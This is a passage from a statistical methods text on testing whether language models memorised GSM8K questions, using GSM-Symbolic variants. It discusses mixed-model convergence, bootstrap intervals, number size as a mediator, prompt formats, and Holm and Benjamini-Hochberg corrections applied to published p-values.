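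Estimates can be accurate even when lme4 gives a convergence warning. Its default search methods don't calculate gradients, and they stop when further moves bring little improvement. *Wrong convergence warnings with glmer in lme4 version 1.1-6* (Davis and Bolker, 2014), a mailing-list exchange that includes a reply from lme4's maintainer, points out that the gradient isn't guaranteed to be small at that point. lme4 also estimates the gradient by taking small steps around the solution, which is sometimes unreliable. According to lme4's help page, *Assessing Convergence for Fitted Models*, the scaled gradient tends to grow with the number of observations, so large datasets can produce warnings even when the fit is good.

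The help page's "gold standard" is to refit with every available optimiser (search method). If they all reach practically the same values, the warning was a false alarm. According to the troubleshooting advice on Quantargo, similar likelihoods with different parameter values mean that the data don't determine the parameters well. Długosz and colleagues compare optimisers and check for separation in their appendix. Separation is unlikely to have caused their disagreements on the original prompt, because every language model solved at least 10 originals and missed at least 9.

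Agreement between optimisers supports the estimate of β₁ but not necessarily its Wald standard error, which lme4 calculates separately from the curvature, also using small steps. This fits the Gemma-2-2b result, where the estimate was plausible but the standard error was several hundred times too small. A profile interval or a bootstrap would be a better check on the standard error than another optimiser.

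The absence of a warning is also weak evidence, because since December 2025 lme4 has skipped the gradient check by default for datasets with more than 10,000 rows. One language model's 5,100 answers are below that limit, but a regression on two language models' answers has 10,200 rows, so lme4 would skip the check.

### Discarded fits

Długosz and colleagues discarded every bootstrap fit that produced a convergence warning. This removed few fits for most language models, but left only 1,207 of 2,000 for Gemma-2-2b.

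Discarding fits that give warnings is harmless if the warnings are unrelated to β₁. But warnings might be more common in some resamples, such as those with many templates that the language model always gets wrong. The remaining fits would then be unrepresentative, and the interval could be too narrow or off-centre. Discarding also throws away good estimates, since many warnings are false alarms.

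Gemma-2-2b's result would probably still be non-significant if the discarded fits were included. If its standard error is about 0.33, roughly 200 of the 1,207 estimates that were kept should be above zero. Even if all 793 discarded estimates were below zero, the p-value would be 2 × 200/2,000 = 0.2. Phi-3.5-mini's result on the Python prompt is much less certain, even though only 102 of its fits were discarded. If three or more of those had estimates above zero, the p-value from all 2,000 fits would be at least 0.05. At the rate seen in the kept fits, two or three of the discarded ones would have estimates above zero.

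Researchers can refit each flagged resample with a second optimiser and calculate the interval with and without the fits that still produce warnings. If the two intervals differ noticeably, researchers should report both, along with the number of discarded fits.

### Could missing random slopes explain the rest?

Długosz and colleagues' equation has no random slope. If the variant effect differs between templates, Wald standard errors are too small, while the template bootstrap partly allows for the differences. The missing slope could therefore explain why, in 11 of the 14 disagreements, the effect was significant only under Wald, but the paper doesn't test this.

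The effect should be smaller here than in the earlier example with 50 originals per template, where false positives reached at least 20%. With a single original, a template whose original is unusually easy can add only one extra correct answer. Varying slopes mainly make that answer harder to predict from the variants. For a language model with Phi-3.5-mini's σ of 2.91, an approximate calculation gives these figures:

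| Standard deviation of the variant effect across templates (log-odds) | Wald standard error too small by a factor of | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5% |
| 1 | 1.08 | 7% |
| 2 | 1.28 | 13% |

The published intervals allow a rough comparison on the Python prompt, for which both versions give results for the same eight language models. The bootstrap intervals were on average about 7% wider than the Wald intervals in log-odds (for three models, the Wald width was calculated from the p-value). That would match a standard deviation of about 1. But the bootstrap intervals ranged from 7% narrower to 18% wider, and 100 templates could produce a gap of this size even if the slopes didn't vary, because the Wald method's parabola is only an approximation.

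A simulation could separate the two explanations. Researchers would generate answers for 100 templates, each with one original and 50 variants, with an average variant effect of zero. They would vary the standard deviation of the slopes from 0 to 2 and keep the other parameters near the fitted values. For each of several thousand simulated datasets, they would fit the random-intercept model and record whether the Wald test and the template bootstrap gave a significant result. If leaving random slopes out of the model is the cause, both methods should give significant results in about 5% of datasets when the slopes don't vary, and only the Wald test's rate should rise as the slopes vary more. If the Wald test's rate is already above 5% when the slopes don't vary, small samples are at least part of the cause.

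The simulation must also give the originals and variants the same spread of difficulties. If the variants had a wider spread, their overall accuracy would be closer to 50% than the originals', and the tests would be detecting a real accuracy difference.

### Penalised and Bayesian fits

When the data are compatible with an infinite odds ratio, a *penalised* fit keeps the estimate finite. It subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood, and the penalty grows as β₁ moves away from zero. For the 20–0 split, one common penalty has the same effect as adding half a pair to each side, which gives an odds ratio of 0.5/20.5 ≈ 0.024.

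A Bayesian fit serves the same purpose by using a prior distribution for β₁. The result depends on the prior when the data contain little information about β₁. With a normal prior centred on zero, the most probable odds ratio for the 20–0 split is about 0.065 if the prior has a standard deviation of 1.5, and about 0.029 if it is 2.5. The profile interval includes every odds ratio below about 0.10, so the prior largely determines which of those values is most probable. Researchers should report the prior and try at least one other.

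Bayesian fitting also gives an interval, without the Wald method's parabolic approximation. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026), 12 language models played 100 games in which the player must discover a hidden rule by testing examples. A Bayesian mixed-effects logistic regression related success to the share of a player's tests whose examples were meant to fit its current hypothesis. The odds ratio was 0.016, and the posterior standard deviation of 0.116 in log-odds implies an interval from about 0.013 to 0.020. The odds ratio is so far from 1 partly because it compares a player that runs only such tests with one that runs none. For an increase of 10 percentage points in the share, the odds ratio is about 0.66.

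That interval may be too narrow because the regression has a random effect for each language model but none for each game, although every game appears 12 times in the data. A prior can stabilise a fit, but it can't replace a random effect that the equation leaves out. Similarly, a Bayesian version of the random-intercept model for GSM-Symbolic would fix Gemma-2-2b's standard error but still assume that every template has the same variant effect.

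## When variants differ from originals in more than one way

Długosz and colleagues found significant variant effects in 8 language models. These effects show that the variants were harder for those models than the originals, but they don't show why.

GSM-Symbolic offers at least three explanations for a gap between scores on the originals and the variants. A model may have memorised the originals, which have been public since 2021. The variants may contain larger numbers. The prompt may also matter, because it uses the standard eight worked examples for GSM8K, and a model may have learned to answer familiar questions in that format. These causes can act together. Memorisation inflates the score on the originals, but if the variants contain larger numbers, both scores may be fair measures on tests of different difficulty.

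The way researchers select variants can also make the set harder. The variants in *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) keep the numbers and the answer but change the story, for example from a spreading plague to a spreading rumour. The researchers treated a variant as possibly too easy when three reference models all agreed on it, and their strictest setting discarded every such variant. Accuracy fell by about 28% on average at that setting, but some of that drop must come from discarding easy questions. On ordinary GSM-Symbolic variants, the newer models they tested lost only about 0.5 to 3.5 points.

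### Are the numbers larger?

Ivanova and colleagues compared the published ranges for the problem about Sophie's toys with the original values, and proposed ranges of their own:

| Quantity | Original | Published range | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total toys | 62 | 100–500 | 10–100 |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5–100 | 4–40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5–100 | 1–20 |
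| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85–200 | 4–40 |

The published ranges can never produce the original question, because its total and its answer are both too small.

To estimate how much this matters, they gave Phi-3.5-mini plain addition problems and fitted a logistic regression to the results. Each extra digit in a sum lowered the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.26. The Sophie problem needs three operations, so they multiplied three probabilities to get the chance of answering all three correctly. This was 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 ≈ 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with the proposed ranges. The gap of 4.5 points is close to the model's published drop of 5.9 points. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gap was 0.8 points (98.2% and 99.0%).

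This is one template out of 100, and the figures for Phi-3.5-mini are probably too pessimistic. By those figures, it would get the arithmetic wrong 13% of the time even with small numbers, but it solved 88% of the originals, which also required getting the non-arithmetic steps right.

Mirzadeh and colleagues explain that they widened the ranges slightly because many random draws break a template's conditions, such as the answer being a whole number. They argue that the numbers are still small enough for the models to handle. As evidence, they extracted the calculations from Gemma-2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

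Those percentages are per calculation, and a question usually needs several. If a question needs three calculations and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the chance of no mistake is 0.989³ ≈ 96.7% on GSM8K and 0.983³ ≈ 95.0% on the variants. This 1.7-point gap is about a fifth of the model's published drop (7.9 points), but half of its drop in the rerun (3.4 points).

Both calculations count only arithmetic mistakes, but larger numbers can also lead a model to choose the wrong steps. Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions with one- and two-digit numbers, at six levels. Level 1 replaces every number with another that has the same number of digits, level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the higher levels go into the millions. For each wrong answer, GPT-4o translated the model's written solution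 into a Python program. If the program gave the right answer, they counted the mistake as an error in arithmetic or in copying a number, and otherwise as a logical error. A manual check found 197 of 200 classifications correct.

Their results for four of the nine main models, in errors per hundred answers, were:

| Language model | Error type | Originals | Same number of digits | 100 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
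| Gemma-2-2b | Logical | 18 | 24.3 | 30.9 |
| | Other | 3 | 3.6 | 14.7 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Logical | 29 | 33.3 | 37.5 |
| | Other | 12 | 9.3 | 25.1 |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | Logical | 10 | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| | Other | 1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| GPT-4o | Logical | 4 | 5.1 | 6.9 |
| | Other | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Averaged over all nine models, new numbers of the same length added 1.5 errors per hundred, and raising them to the 100–1,000 range added another 12.6, of which 3.3 were logical errors (all calculated). The numbers increased much more than they do in GSM-Symbolic, so the 12.6 can't be applied there, but it shows that number size alone can lower accuracy a great deal in models of this kind. The stronger o3-mini made 4 to 6 logical errors per hundred at every level.

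### Testing for a shift in number size

Długosz and colleagues used a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to compare all the integers in the originals with all those in the variants. The test finds the size at which the shares of smaller integers differ most, and D is the difference at that size. D was 0.12 (p < 0.001), with the originals having the larger share of smaller integers by 12 percentage points.

The test assumes that all the integers are independent, but the 50 variants of each template draw their numbers from the same ranges. If the originals contain 350 integers and the variants 17,500, a D of 0.12 gives a p-value of about 0.0001. If the variants' integers carried only as much information as 350 independent ones, the p-value would be about 0.013. The test also ignores the pairing of originals with their variants, and accounting for it could lower the p-value.

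A better method is to calculate one difference per template (the average size of the numbers in its variants minus the size in its original) and resample whole templates. But for these particular questions, the shift can be calculated exactly from the two files, and its size matters more than its p-value.

### Adding number size to the regression

Długosz and colleagues then added number size to their mixed model. For each question they calculated γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the integers written in digits. The logarithm of 10 is 1 and that of 100 is 2, so γ rises by 1 whenever one number becomes ten times larger. For the original Sophie problem,

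γ = log 31 + log 8 + log 9 + log 62 ≈ 1.49 + 0.90 + 0.95 + 1.79 ≈ 5.14

A variant with 40 blocks, 25 animals, 30 rings and a total of 200 has a γ of 6.78. The new equation is

log( pₜᵢ / (1 − pₜᵢ) ) = β₀ + β₁xₜᵢ + β₂(γₜᵢ − γ̄) + uₜ

where γ̄ is the average of γ over all the questions. Subtracting it, which statisticians call centring, changes only the meaning of β₀. The variant effect β₁ now compares an original with a variant of the same template that has the same γ, and e^β₂ is the odds ratio for one extra unit of γ. For Phi-2 that odds ratio is 0.76, so the step from 5.14 to 6.78 would multiply its odds by 0.76^1.64 ≈ 0.64.

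These are the results for the eight models with a significant variant effect. The p-values are uncorrected, and the last column is calculated from the rounded odds ratios.

| Language model | Variant odds ratio, without γ | p | Variant odds ratio, with γ | p | Share of log odds ratio removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23 | <0.001 | 0.31 | <0.001 | 20% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33 | 0.013 | 0.59 | 0.239 | 52% |
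| Gemma-2b | 0.42 | 0.030 | 0.49 | 0.081 | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43 | 0.024 | 0.40 | 0.013 | none |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47 | 0.042 | 0.49 | 0.046 | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49 | 0.026 | 0.45 | 0.013 | none |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50 | 0.043 | 0.58 | 0.133 | 21% |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.66 | 0.207 | 40% |

After controlling for number size, four models lose significance and four keep it. Długosz and colleagues conclude that number size accounts for significance in half of the cases, but it does not account for the effect in half of them. Controlling for number size removed about a fifth of the log odds ratio for Phi-2, Gemma-2b and Gemma-7b-it. Phi-2 stayed significant because its odds ratio started much further from 1, while the two Gemma models started with p-values of 0.030 and 0.043, so a small shift was enough to make them lose significance. Phi-3.5-mini was the only model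 for which number size removed about half of the effect.

Adding a covariate can also make a result non-significant by widening its interval, because the regression has to separate two variables that tend to change together. This was a minor factor here, since the standard errors implied by the p-values grew by about 6% at most. The 50 variants of each template have different numbers, so the regression can estimate the effect of number size fairly precisely without the originals.

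Researchers could measure the explained share by fitting both equations to each bootstrap resample and recording the proportional change in β₁. An interval for that change would show whether 20% is distinguishable from zero, or from 60%. They should also report the change in percentage points of accuracy, because adding a predictor can change an odds ratio even without confounding.

Długosz and colleagues acknowledge that γ doesn't account for fractions, decimals or the difficulty of particular operations. It also leaves out the intermediate results and the answer, which rises from 14 to 105 in the Sophie example. If γ captures number size poorly, adjusting for it removes too little of the effect of number size, so the effect that remains in Gemma-2-9b or Llama-3-8B isn't necessarily due to memorisation.

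Another problem is that γ rises with how many numbers a question has as well as their size, and problems with more numbers tend to need more steps. Adding each template's average γ as a separate term would keep differences between problems out of β₂.

### Should number size count as part of the effect?

Number size is a *mediator* here, a variable through which rewriting leads to wrong answers, although Długosz and colleagues call it a confound. Strictly, a confounder influences both the treatment and the outcome, but here the rewriting itself produces the larger numbers.

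*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) separates a *total effect*, which runs through every path, from a *direct effect*, which leaves out the paths through other variables. The mixed model without γ estimates the total effect of replacing originals with variants. With γ added, it estimates the part of that effect that doesn't pass through number size, as far as γ measures number size.

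The useful estimate depends on the claim. The total effect is enough to say that a model does worse on these variants. To say that it memorised the originals, researchers need to remove the effect of number size. The claim that it can't reason is harder to settle. Długosz and colleagues argue that arithmetic failures aren't reasoning errors, but Shrestha and colleagues found that larger numbers also produce logical errors. Adjusting for number size can therefore remove real reasoning failures along with arithmetic slips.

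### Other prompts

Długosz and colleagues also tested the eight models with four other prompts, using the same questions but rewriting the eight worked solutions:

- The *simple* prompt words the solutions differently.
- The *structured* prompt divides each solution into what is given, what to find and the working.
- The *code* prompt asks for a short Python function, which an interpreter runs to get the answer.
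- The *structured code* prompt combines the two ideas.

The odds ratios for the variant effect are below, with an asterisk for p < 0.05 before correction.

| Language model | Original prompt | Simple | Structured | Code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.23* | 0.46* | 0.23* | 1.58 | 0.76 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.33* | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.51* | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2b | 0.42* | 0.26* | 1.54 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
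| Gemma-2-9b | 0.43* | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Mathstral-7B | 0.47* | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.74 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.49* | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 1.10 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.50* | 1.11 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 | 0.50* | 0.98 | 0.60 | 1.25 | 0.76 |

Five of the eight models show no significant variant effect under any of the four new prompts. Długosz and colleagues interpret this partly as reliance on superficial patterns, though they can't rule out extreme sensitivity to formatting.

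Some of the effects remained, however. Gemma-7b-it has an odds ratio of 0.50 with both the original prompt and the code prompt, but it is significant only with the original prompt. Gemma-2-9b's odds ratio rose from 0.43 to 0.50 with the simple prompt. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the simple prompt and 16% with the structured one, partly because it often returned nothing. We can therefore learn little about variants from its results with those two prompts.

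This experiment included the eight models because their effects were significant with the original prompt, and some probably reached significance partly by luck. Their effects would therefore tend to shrink in a new test, whatever the prompt. Testing the other 12 models with the new prompts would show how much shrinkage to expect.

Phi-2 is the clearest case. Moving from the original prompt to the code prompt raised its accuracy on the variants from 39.7% to 66.6%, but on the originals only from 60% to 63%. The confidence intervals for the odds ratios, 0.13 to 0.39 with the original prompt and 0.82 to 3.12 with the code prompt, don't overlap. This suggests that Phi-2's weakness is calculation, as Długosz and colleagues conclude. But including γ removed only a fifth of Phi-2's effect, so either γ misses much of what makes the sums hard or the code prompt helps in some other way. Phi-2 also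 gave many empty answers, but only with the original prompt. These can't be the whole explanation, because it still lost 17 points with the structured prompt.

Fitting one regression to the answers from two prompts, with an *interaction* term, is a better way to test whether the prompt changes the variant effect than comparing significance asterisks across prompts. The interaction term estimates how much the variant effect differs between the prompts. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) used this approach to study whether errors inserted into a model's written reasoning carry through to its answer. The type of error and the difficulty of the task had varied together, so the researchers ran the missing combinations and fitted both factors and their interaction to 28,584 results. All three terms were significant, but the effect of difficulty was about a hundred times larger than that of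 error type.

### Variants that change one thing at a time

Instead of adjusting afterwards, researchers can write variants that differ from the originals in only one respect. Mirzadeh and colleagues partly did this by changing only the names, only the numbers, or both. Average accuracy was much closer to accuracy on the originals when only the names changed, and it fell further when the numbers changed. This suggests that the names matter little. But changing the numbers changes both their size and the answer, so the fall could come from harder arithmetic or from the loss of a memorised answer.

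Separate sets of variants can isolate these causes:

| Variant set | What changes | Compare with | What a drop suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| New names | Names only | Originals | Reliance on the exact text |
| New numbers, same number of digits | Numbers and answer | New names | A memorised answer or familiar numbers |
| Larger numbers | Number size | Same-digit numbers | Difficulty with larger numbers |
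| New story | Wording, with the same numbers and answer | New names | Reliance on a familiar story |

Each set should use the same templates, and the numbered sets should keep the new names, so that each comparison involves one change. As a further control, Stolfo and colleagues change the numbers but keep the answer, for example by replacing 12 + 13 with 10 + 15, so that a drop in accuracy can't come from a change in the answer.

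Most of these comparisons are between two sets of variants, so they are much more precise than a comparison with the originals. If each set had 50 variants per template and scores varied as much as Phi-3.5-mini's did in the rerun, the standard error of the accuracy difference would be about 2.43 × √(1/50 + 1/50) ≈ 0.5 points, compared with 2.45 for originals against variants. The standard error would be larger if the effect of the change varied between templates.

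Only the comparison of originals with new names still depends on one answer per template. Shrestha and colleagues' same-digit results also have this weakness. Gemma-2-2b made 6 more logical errors per hundred on the new numbers than on the originals, which they consider a possible sign of leakage, but two other models made about 2 fewer.

A number range should include the original value, but the new values can still be larger on average. The published range for building blocks, 5 to 100, includes the original 31, but its midpoint is over 50. Researchers can also match the average size or keep the number of digits the same. Even then the sums may become harder, for example if the people who wrote the originals preferred round numbers. In Ivanova and colleagues' regression, each carried digit multiplied Llama-3-8B-Instruct's odds of a correct sum by about 0.81, though carrying had no clear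 effect on Phi-3.5-mini. Before running any model, researchers can check for this by having a program list the sums in both sets and compare their digits and carries.

When researchers can't make the two sets equally hard, other models can help measure the difference. *ConStat* (2024) converts a model's score on the rewritten benchmark into the score that a reference model of the same rank gets on the original. Suppose a model scores 75% on the variants, and reference models of that rank score 79% on the originals. If the model scores 87% on the originals, the extra 8 points suggest leakage, while the 4-point gap between 75% and 79% reflects the difference in difficulty. The method works less well if the reference models were also trained on the originals, because their inflated scores make leakage look like a difference in difficulty. *ConStat* partly guards against this by testing each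 reference model against the others and removing those that appear contaminated.

When a model gets nearly everything right, its accuracy is of little use for comparing originals with variants, but the length of its answers may differ. Shrestha and colleagues found that o3-mini was equally accurate on the originals and on variants with the same number of digits, but it used an average of 253 tokens (pieces of text) on the originals and 288 on the variants. They suggest that it may have seen the originals before and needed less reasoning to answer them.

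## Correcting for tests on many models

The eight significant variant effects that Długosz and colleagues found came from 20 tests, one for each language model. If none of the 20 models had a variant effect, tests at the 0.05 level would still produce about 20 × 0.05 = 1 false positive on average. If the tests were also independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

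If a researcher tested 20 models that the variants don't affect and reported the most striking result, that result would be a false positive about two times in three.

The 20 tests are not independent, because all the models answered the same questions. If the 100 originals happen to be a little easier than their variants, many models will do better on the originals. The expected number of false positives is still one, but the chance of at least one is no longer 64%. In the extreme case where all 20 tests always agreed, there would be no false positives 95% of the time and 20 the other 5%.

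A *family* is a set of tests over which statisticians control errors. The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false positive in the family. The *false discovery rate* is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant.

### The Bonferroni and Holm procedures

The Bonferroni procedure controls the family-wise error rate by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Multiplying each p-value by 20 and comparing the result with 0.05 is equivalent.

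Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, described a version that relaxes the threshold as it goes. For m tests at significance level α, it has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), the next with α/(m − 2), and so on. The largest p-value faces α itself.
3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Only the results before it are significant.

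Every result that is significant under Bonferroni is also significant under Holm, because Holm's thresholds start at Bonferroni's and only go up.

Researchers usually report the results of Holm's procedure as corrected p-values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. With m tests, they multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on, and replace anything above 1 with 1. If a product is smaller than the corrected value before it, they use that earlier value instead. This matches the stopping rule, under which a result can't be significant if one with a smaller p-value is not.

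A corrected p-value is the smallest family-wise error rate at which a result would count as significant. *Adjusted p-values for simultaneous inference* discusses these values for Bonferroni's procedure and several modifications, including Holm's. It finds the modifications much more powerful than the original and recommends using them more widely.

### Why Holm's procedure works

Suppose m₀ of the m models have no variant effect, so their null hypotheses are true. A false positive occurs if the procedure declares any of these models significant. If it does, let k be the position of the first such model in the sorted list.

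1. The k − 1 results before it are all real effects. There are only m − m₀ real effects, so k − 1 ≤ m − m₀.
2. Rearranging gives m − k + 1 ≥ m₀. The threshold at position k, which is α/(m − k + 1), is therefore at most α/m₀.
3. So a false positive can occur only if at least one of the m₀ unaffected models has a p-value of α/m₀ or less.
4. Each of them has a probability of at most α/m₀ of doing so. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, which here is m₀ × α/m₀ = α.

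The rule about sums in step 4 holds even if the events are dependent, so the proof doesn't need independent tests. The proof also works for any m₀. For example, if 12 of the 20 models had no variant effect, a false positive would require at least one of those 12 to have a p-value of at most 0.05/12 ≈ 0.0042.

Hommel (1988) derives the same procedure in a different way. A model counts as significant only if every group of models that contains it passes a Bonferroni test, meaning that the group's smallest p-value is at most 0.05 divided by the size of the group. A false positive can occur only if the group of all unaffected models passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. Phi-3.5-mini is not significant because the group of all 19 models other than Phi-2 fails the test. The smallest p-value in that group is Phi-3.5-mini's 0.013, which is above the threshold of 0.0026.

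Both arguments require each p-value to be valid. A correction can't detect a faulty p-value like Gemma-2-2b's Wald result, and a p-value that is far too small is more likely to stay significant after correction than a valid one.

### Holm's procedure on the 20 published p-values

The p-values below come from Długosz and colleagues' template bootstrap on the original prompt format. The products are calculated from the rounded p-values, and the last column shows the published corrected values.

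| Rank | Language model | p-value | Multiplier | Product | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-2 | <0.001 | 20 | <0.02 | <0.001 |
| 2 | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.013 | 19 | 0.247 | 0.250 |
| 3 | Gemma-2-9b | 0.024 | 18 | 0.432 | 0.432 |
| 4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.025 | 17 | 0.425 | 0.432 |
| 5 | Llama-3-8B | 0.026 | 16 | 0.416 | 0.432 |
| 6 | Gemma-2b | 0.030 | 15 | 0.450 | 0.443 |
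| 7 | Mathstral-7B | 0.042 | 14 | 0.588 | 0.588 |
| 8 | Gemma-7b-it | 0.043 | 13 | 0.559 | 0.588 |
| 9 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.072 | 12 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| 10 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.078 | 11 | 0.858 | 0.864 |
| 11–20 | The other ten | 0.190 to 0.993 | 10 to 1 | 0.99 or more | 1.000 |

The rule that corrected values never decrease raises the value at ranks 4, 5, 8 and 10. At rank 4, for example, 0.025 × 17 = 0.425 is lower than the corrected value of 0.432 at rank 3, so the corrected value is also 0.432. The products for Phi-3.5-mini and Gemma-2b differ slightly from the published values because the p-values in the table are rounded.

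Eight models show a significant effect before correction, and only Phi-2 does after it. Długosz and colleagues chose Holm over Bonferroni to avoid penalising marginal but real effects, but Bonferroni would also have left only Phi-2 significant. Phi-3.5-mini's corrected p-value would have been 0.26 instead of 0.25. Holm's advantage grows with the number of strong effects in a family, because each one lowers the multiplier for the rest, and this family has only one.

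### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

In 1995 Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that controls the false discovery rate. If researchers declared every p-value up to 0.05 significant, 20 unaffected models would produce one false positive on average. There were eight significant results, so a rough upper estimate of the false share is 1/8, or 12.5%. The procedure does this calculation at every p-value in the sorted list:

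estimated false share at rank k = m × pₖ / k

It then finds the last rank where the estimate is at or below the chosen rate, and declares that result and everything above it significant. With the 20 published p-values, the estimates are:

| Rank | Language model | p-value | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phi-2 | <0.001 | under 2% |
| 2 | Phi-3.5-mini | 0.013 | 13.2% |
| 3 | Gemma-2-9b | 0.024 | 16.0% |
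| 4 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 0.025 | 12.5% |
| 5 | Llama-3-8B | 0.026 | 10.4% |
| 6 | Gemma-2b | 0.030 | 9.8% |
| 7 | Mathstral-7B | 0.042 | 12.0% |
| 8 | Gemma-7b-it | 0.043 | 10.7% |
| 9 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0.072 | 16.0% |

At a false discovery rate of 5%, only Phi-2 is significant, as with Holm. At 10%, six models are significant because Gemma-2b, at rank 6, is the last to qualify, although the estimates at ranks 2 to 5 are above 10%. At 11%, all eight would be significant.

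The result at 10% is fragile. Gemma-2b's published values imply that 29 of its 1,963 bootstrap estimates were on the far side of zero. With 30, its estimated false share would have been 10.2%, and only one model would have been significant instead of six. The other five results also depend on including Phi-2 in the family. Without it, none of the remaining 19 models would be significant at 10%, because a strong effect raises the rank of every weaker one.

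The 10% is an average over many studies, so it doesn't mean that 10% of these six results are false. The proof covers only independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. The 20 tests are probably positively dependent because they share the same questions, but they may not meet the exact condition. A stricter version of the procedure, which allows any dependence, divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6. Only Phi-2 would then remain significant, even at 10%.

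Controlling the family-wise error rate makes sense when a single false positive would do harm, for example if a report will accuse a developer of training on test questions. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, where researchers want a list of models for further experiments and can tolerate a few false leads. Długosz and colleagues used their eight uncorrected results this way, to decide which models to test with other prompts. Someone who had already decided to use Phi-3.5-mini and wants to know only about that model can reasonably look at its own p-value of 0.013.

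### Choosing the family

The number of significant results depends on which tests researchers put in the family. Applying Holm's procedure to the same 20 p-values, divided in different ways, gives these results (calculated):

| Family | Tests per family | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Each model alone | 1 | Eight models |
| Models of one series (Phi, Llama, Mistral or Gemma) | 2 to 9 | Phi-2 and Phi-3.5-mini |
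| All models | 20 | Phi-2 |

Phi-3.5-mini's result is significant in a study of only the four Phi models because the Holm-Bonferroni correction multiplies its p-value by 3 instead of 19. A researcher who saw the p-values first could find a reason to study only Phi models, so researchers need to choose the family of tests before running any of them.

A useful rule is that a family should contain every test whose false positive could lead to the same false claim. The claim that some of these 20 models have a variant effect needs a family of 20. The claim that one model does worse on variants under at least one of five prompts needs a family of five. A claim that requires every test to be significant needs no correction. For example, a researcher might choose Phi-2 in advance and claim that it does worse on variants with all three prompts that ask for an answer in words. If it did no worse with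 one of those prompts, the claim would require a false positive in that prompt's test, which has a probability of at most 5%.

Długosz and colleagues correct across models, separately for the variant effect and the effect of number size. For the four new prompts, they correct across the eight models tested with each prompt. Two more variant effects remain significant after that correction, Gemma-2b's with the simple prompt and Phi-2's with the structured prompt. If the 20 original tests and these 32 were corrected as a single family, the first threshold would be about 0.001. The same three results would probably still be significant, because their confidence intervals imply p-values of about 0.0001 or less.

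Other recent studies have grouped their tests differently. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on French questions with missing apostrophes, missing accents or typing errors. It compared the original questions with versions at two intensities of error, using accuracy and three measures of the quality of the models' predicted probabilities. Holm's procedure was applied to all 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 tests together. Twelve were significant, but only two of those concerned accuracy, although accuracy fell in all 12 comparisons. Correcting for the 12 accuracy tests alone would have raised the first threshold from 0.0010 to 0.0042. The larger family suits the claim that such errors affect performance in some way, but it is strict for a reader who cares only about accuracy.

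In *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?*, Leins, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) used much smaller families. They compared three ways of using several model calls per question with a single call, on programming, chess and mathematics problems. They fitted a mixed logistic model to each benchmark and applied Holm's procedure to its three comparisons. Four of the nine comparisons were significant. The weakest of these was for a method in which the model criticises and revises its own answer to a mathematics problem, with an odds ratio of 1.99 and a corrected p-value of 0.024. Holm's procedure had multiplied the p-value by 2, so the uncorrected value must have been about 0.012. If all nine comparisons had formed one family, the multiplier would have been 6 and the corrected p-value 0.071.

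Leins and colleagues state their findings one benchmark at a time, so correcting within each benchmark matches their claims. But each of the three families of tests has its own 5% limit, so the probability of a false positive somewhere in the study can be as high as 15%.

*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure only to its main tests. It treats the separate analyses of each benchmark as exploratory and reports their raw p-values. Leaving the exploratory tests out of the correction avoids making the main tests stricter, but the exploratory results then deserve less weight. The paper's introduction nevertheless states that ChatGPT's web interface and its programming interface differed significantly in accuracy on SafetyBench, a set of safety questions. That claim comes from exploratory tests, with raw p-values of 0.025 without web search and 0.003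 with it.

### The case against correcting

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued against routine correction in his 1990 paper *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons*. Correction reduces false positives but misses more real effects. Rothman also objected to the assumption behind it, that chance is the first explanation for everything in the data. Researchers study the world because they expect to find regularities in it, and he thought they should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong.

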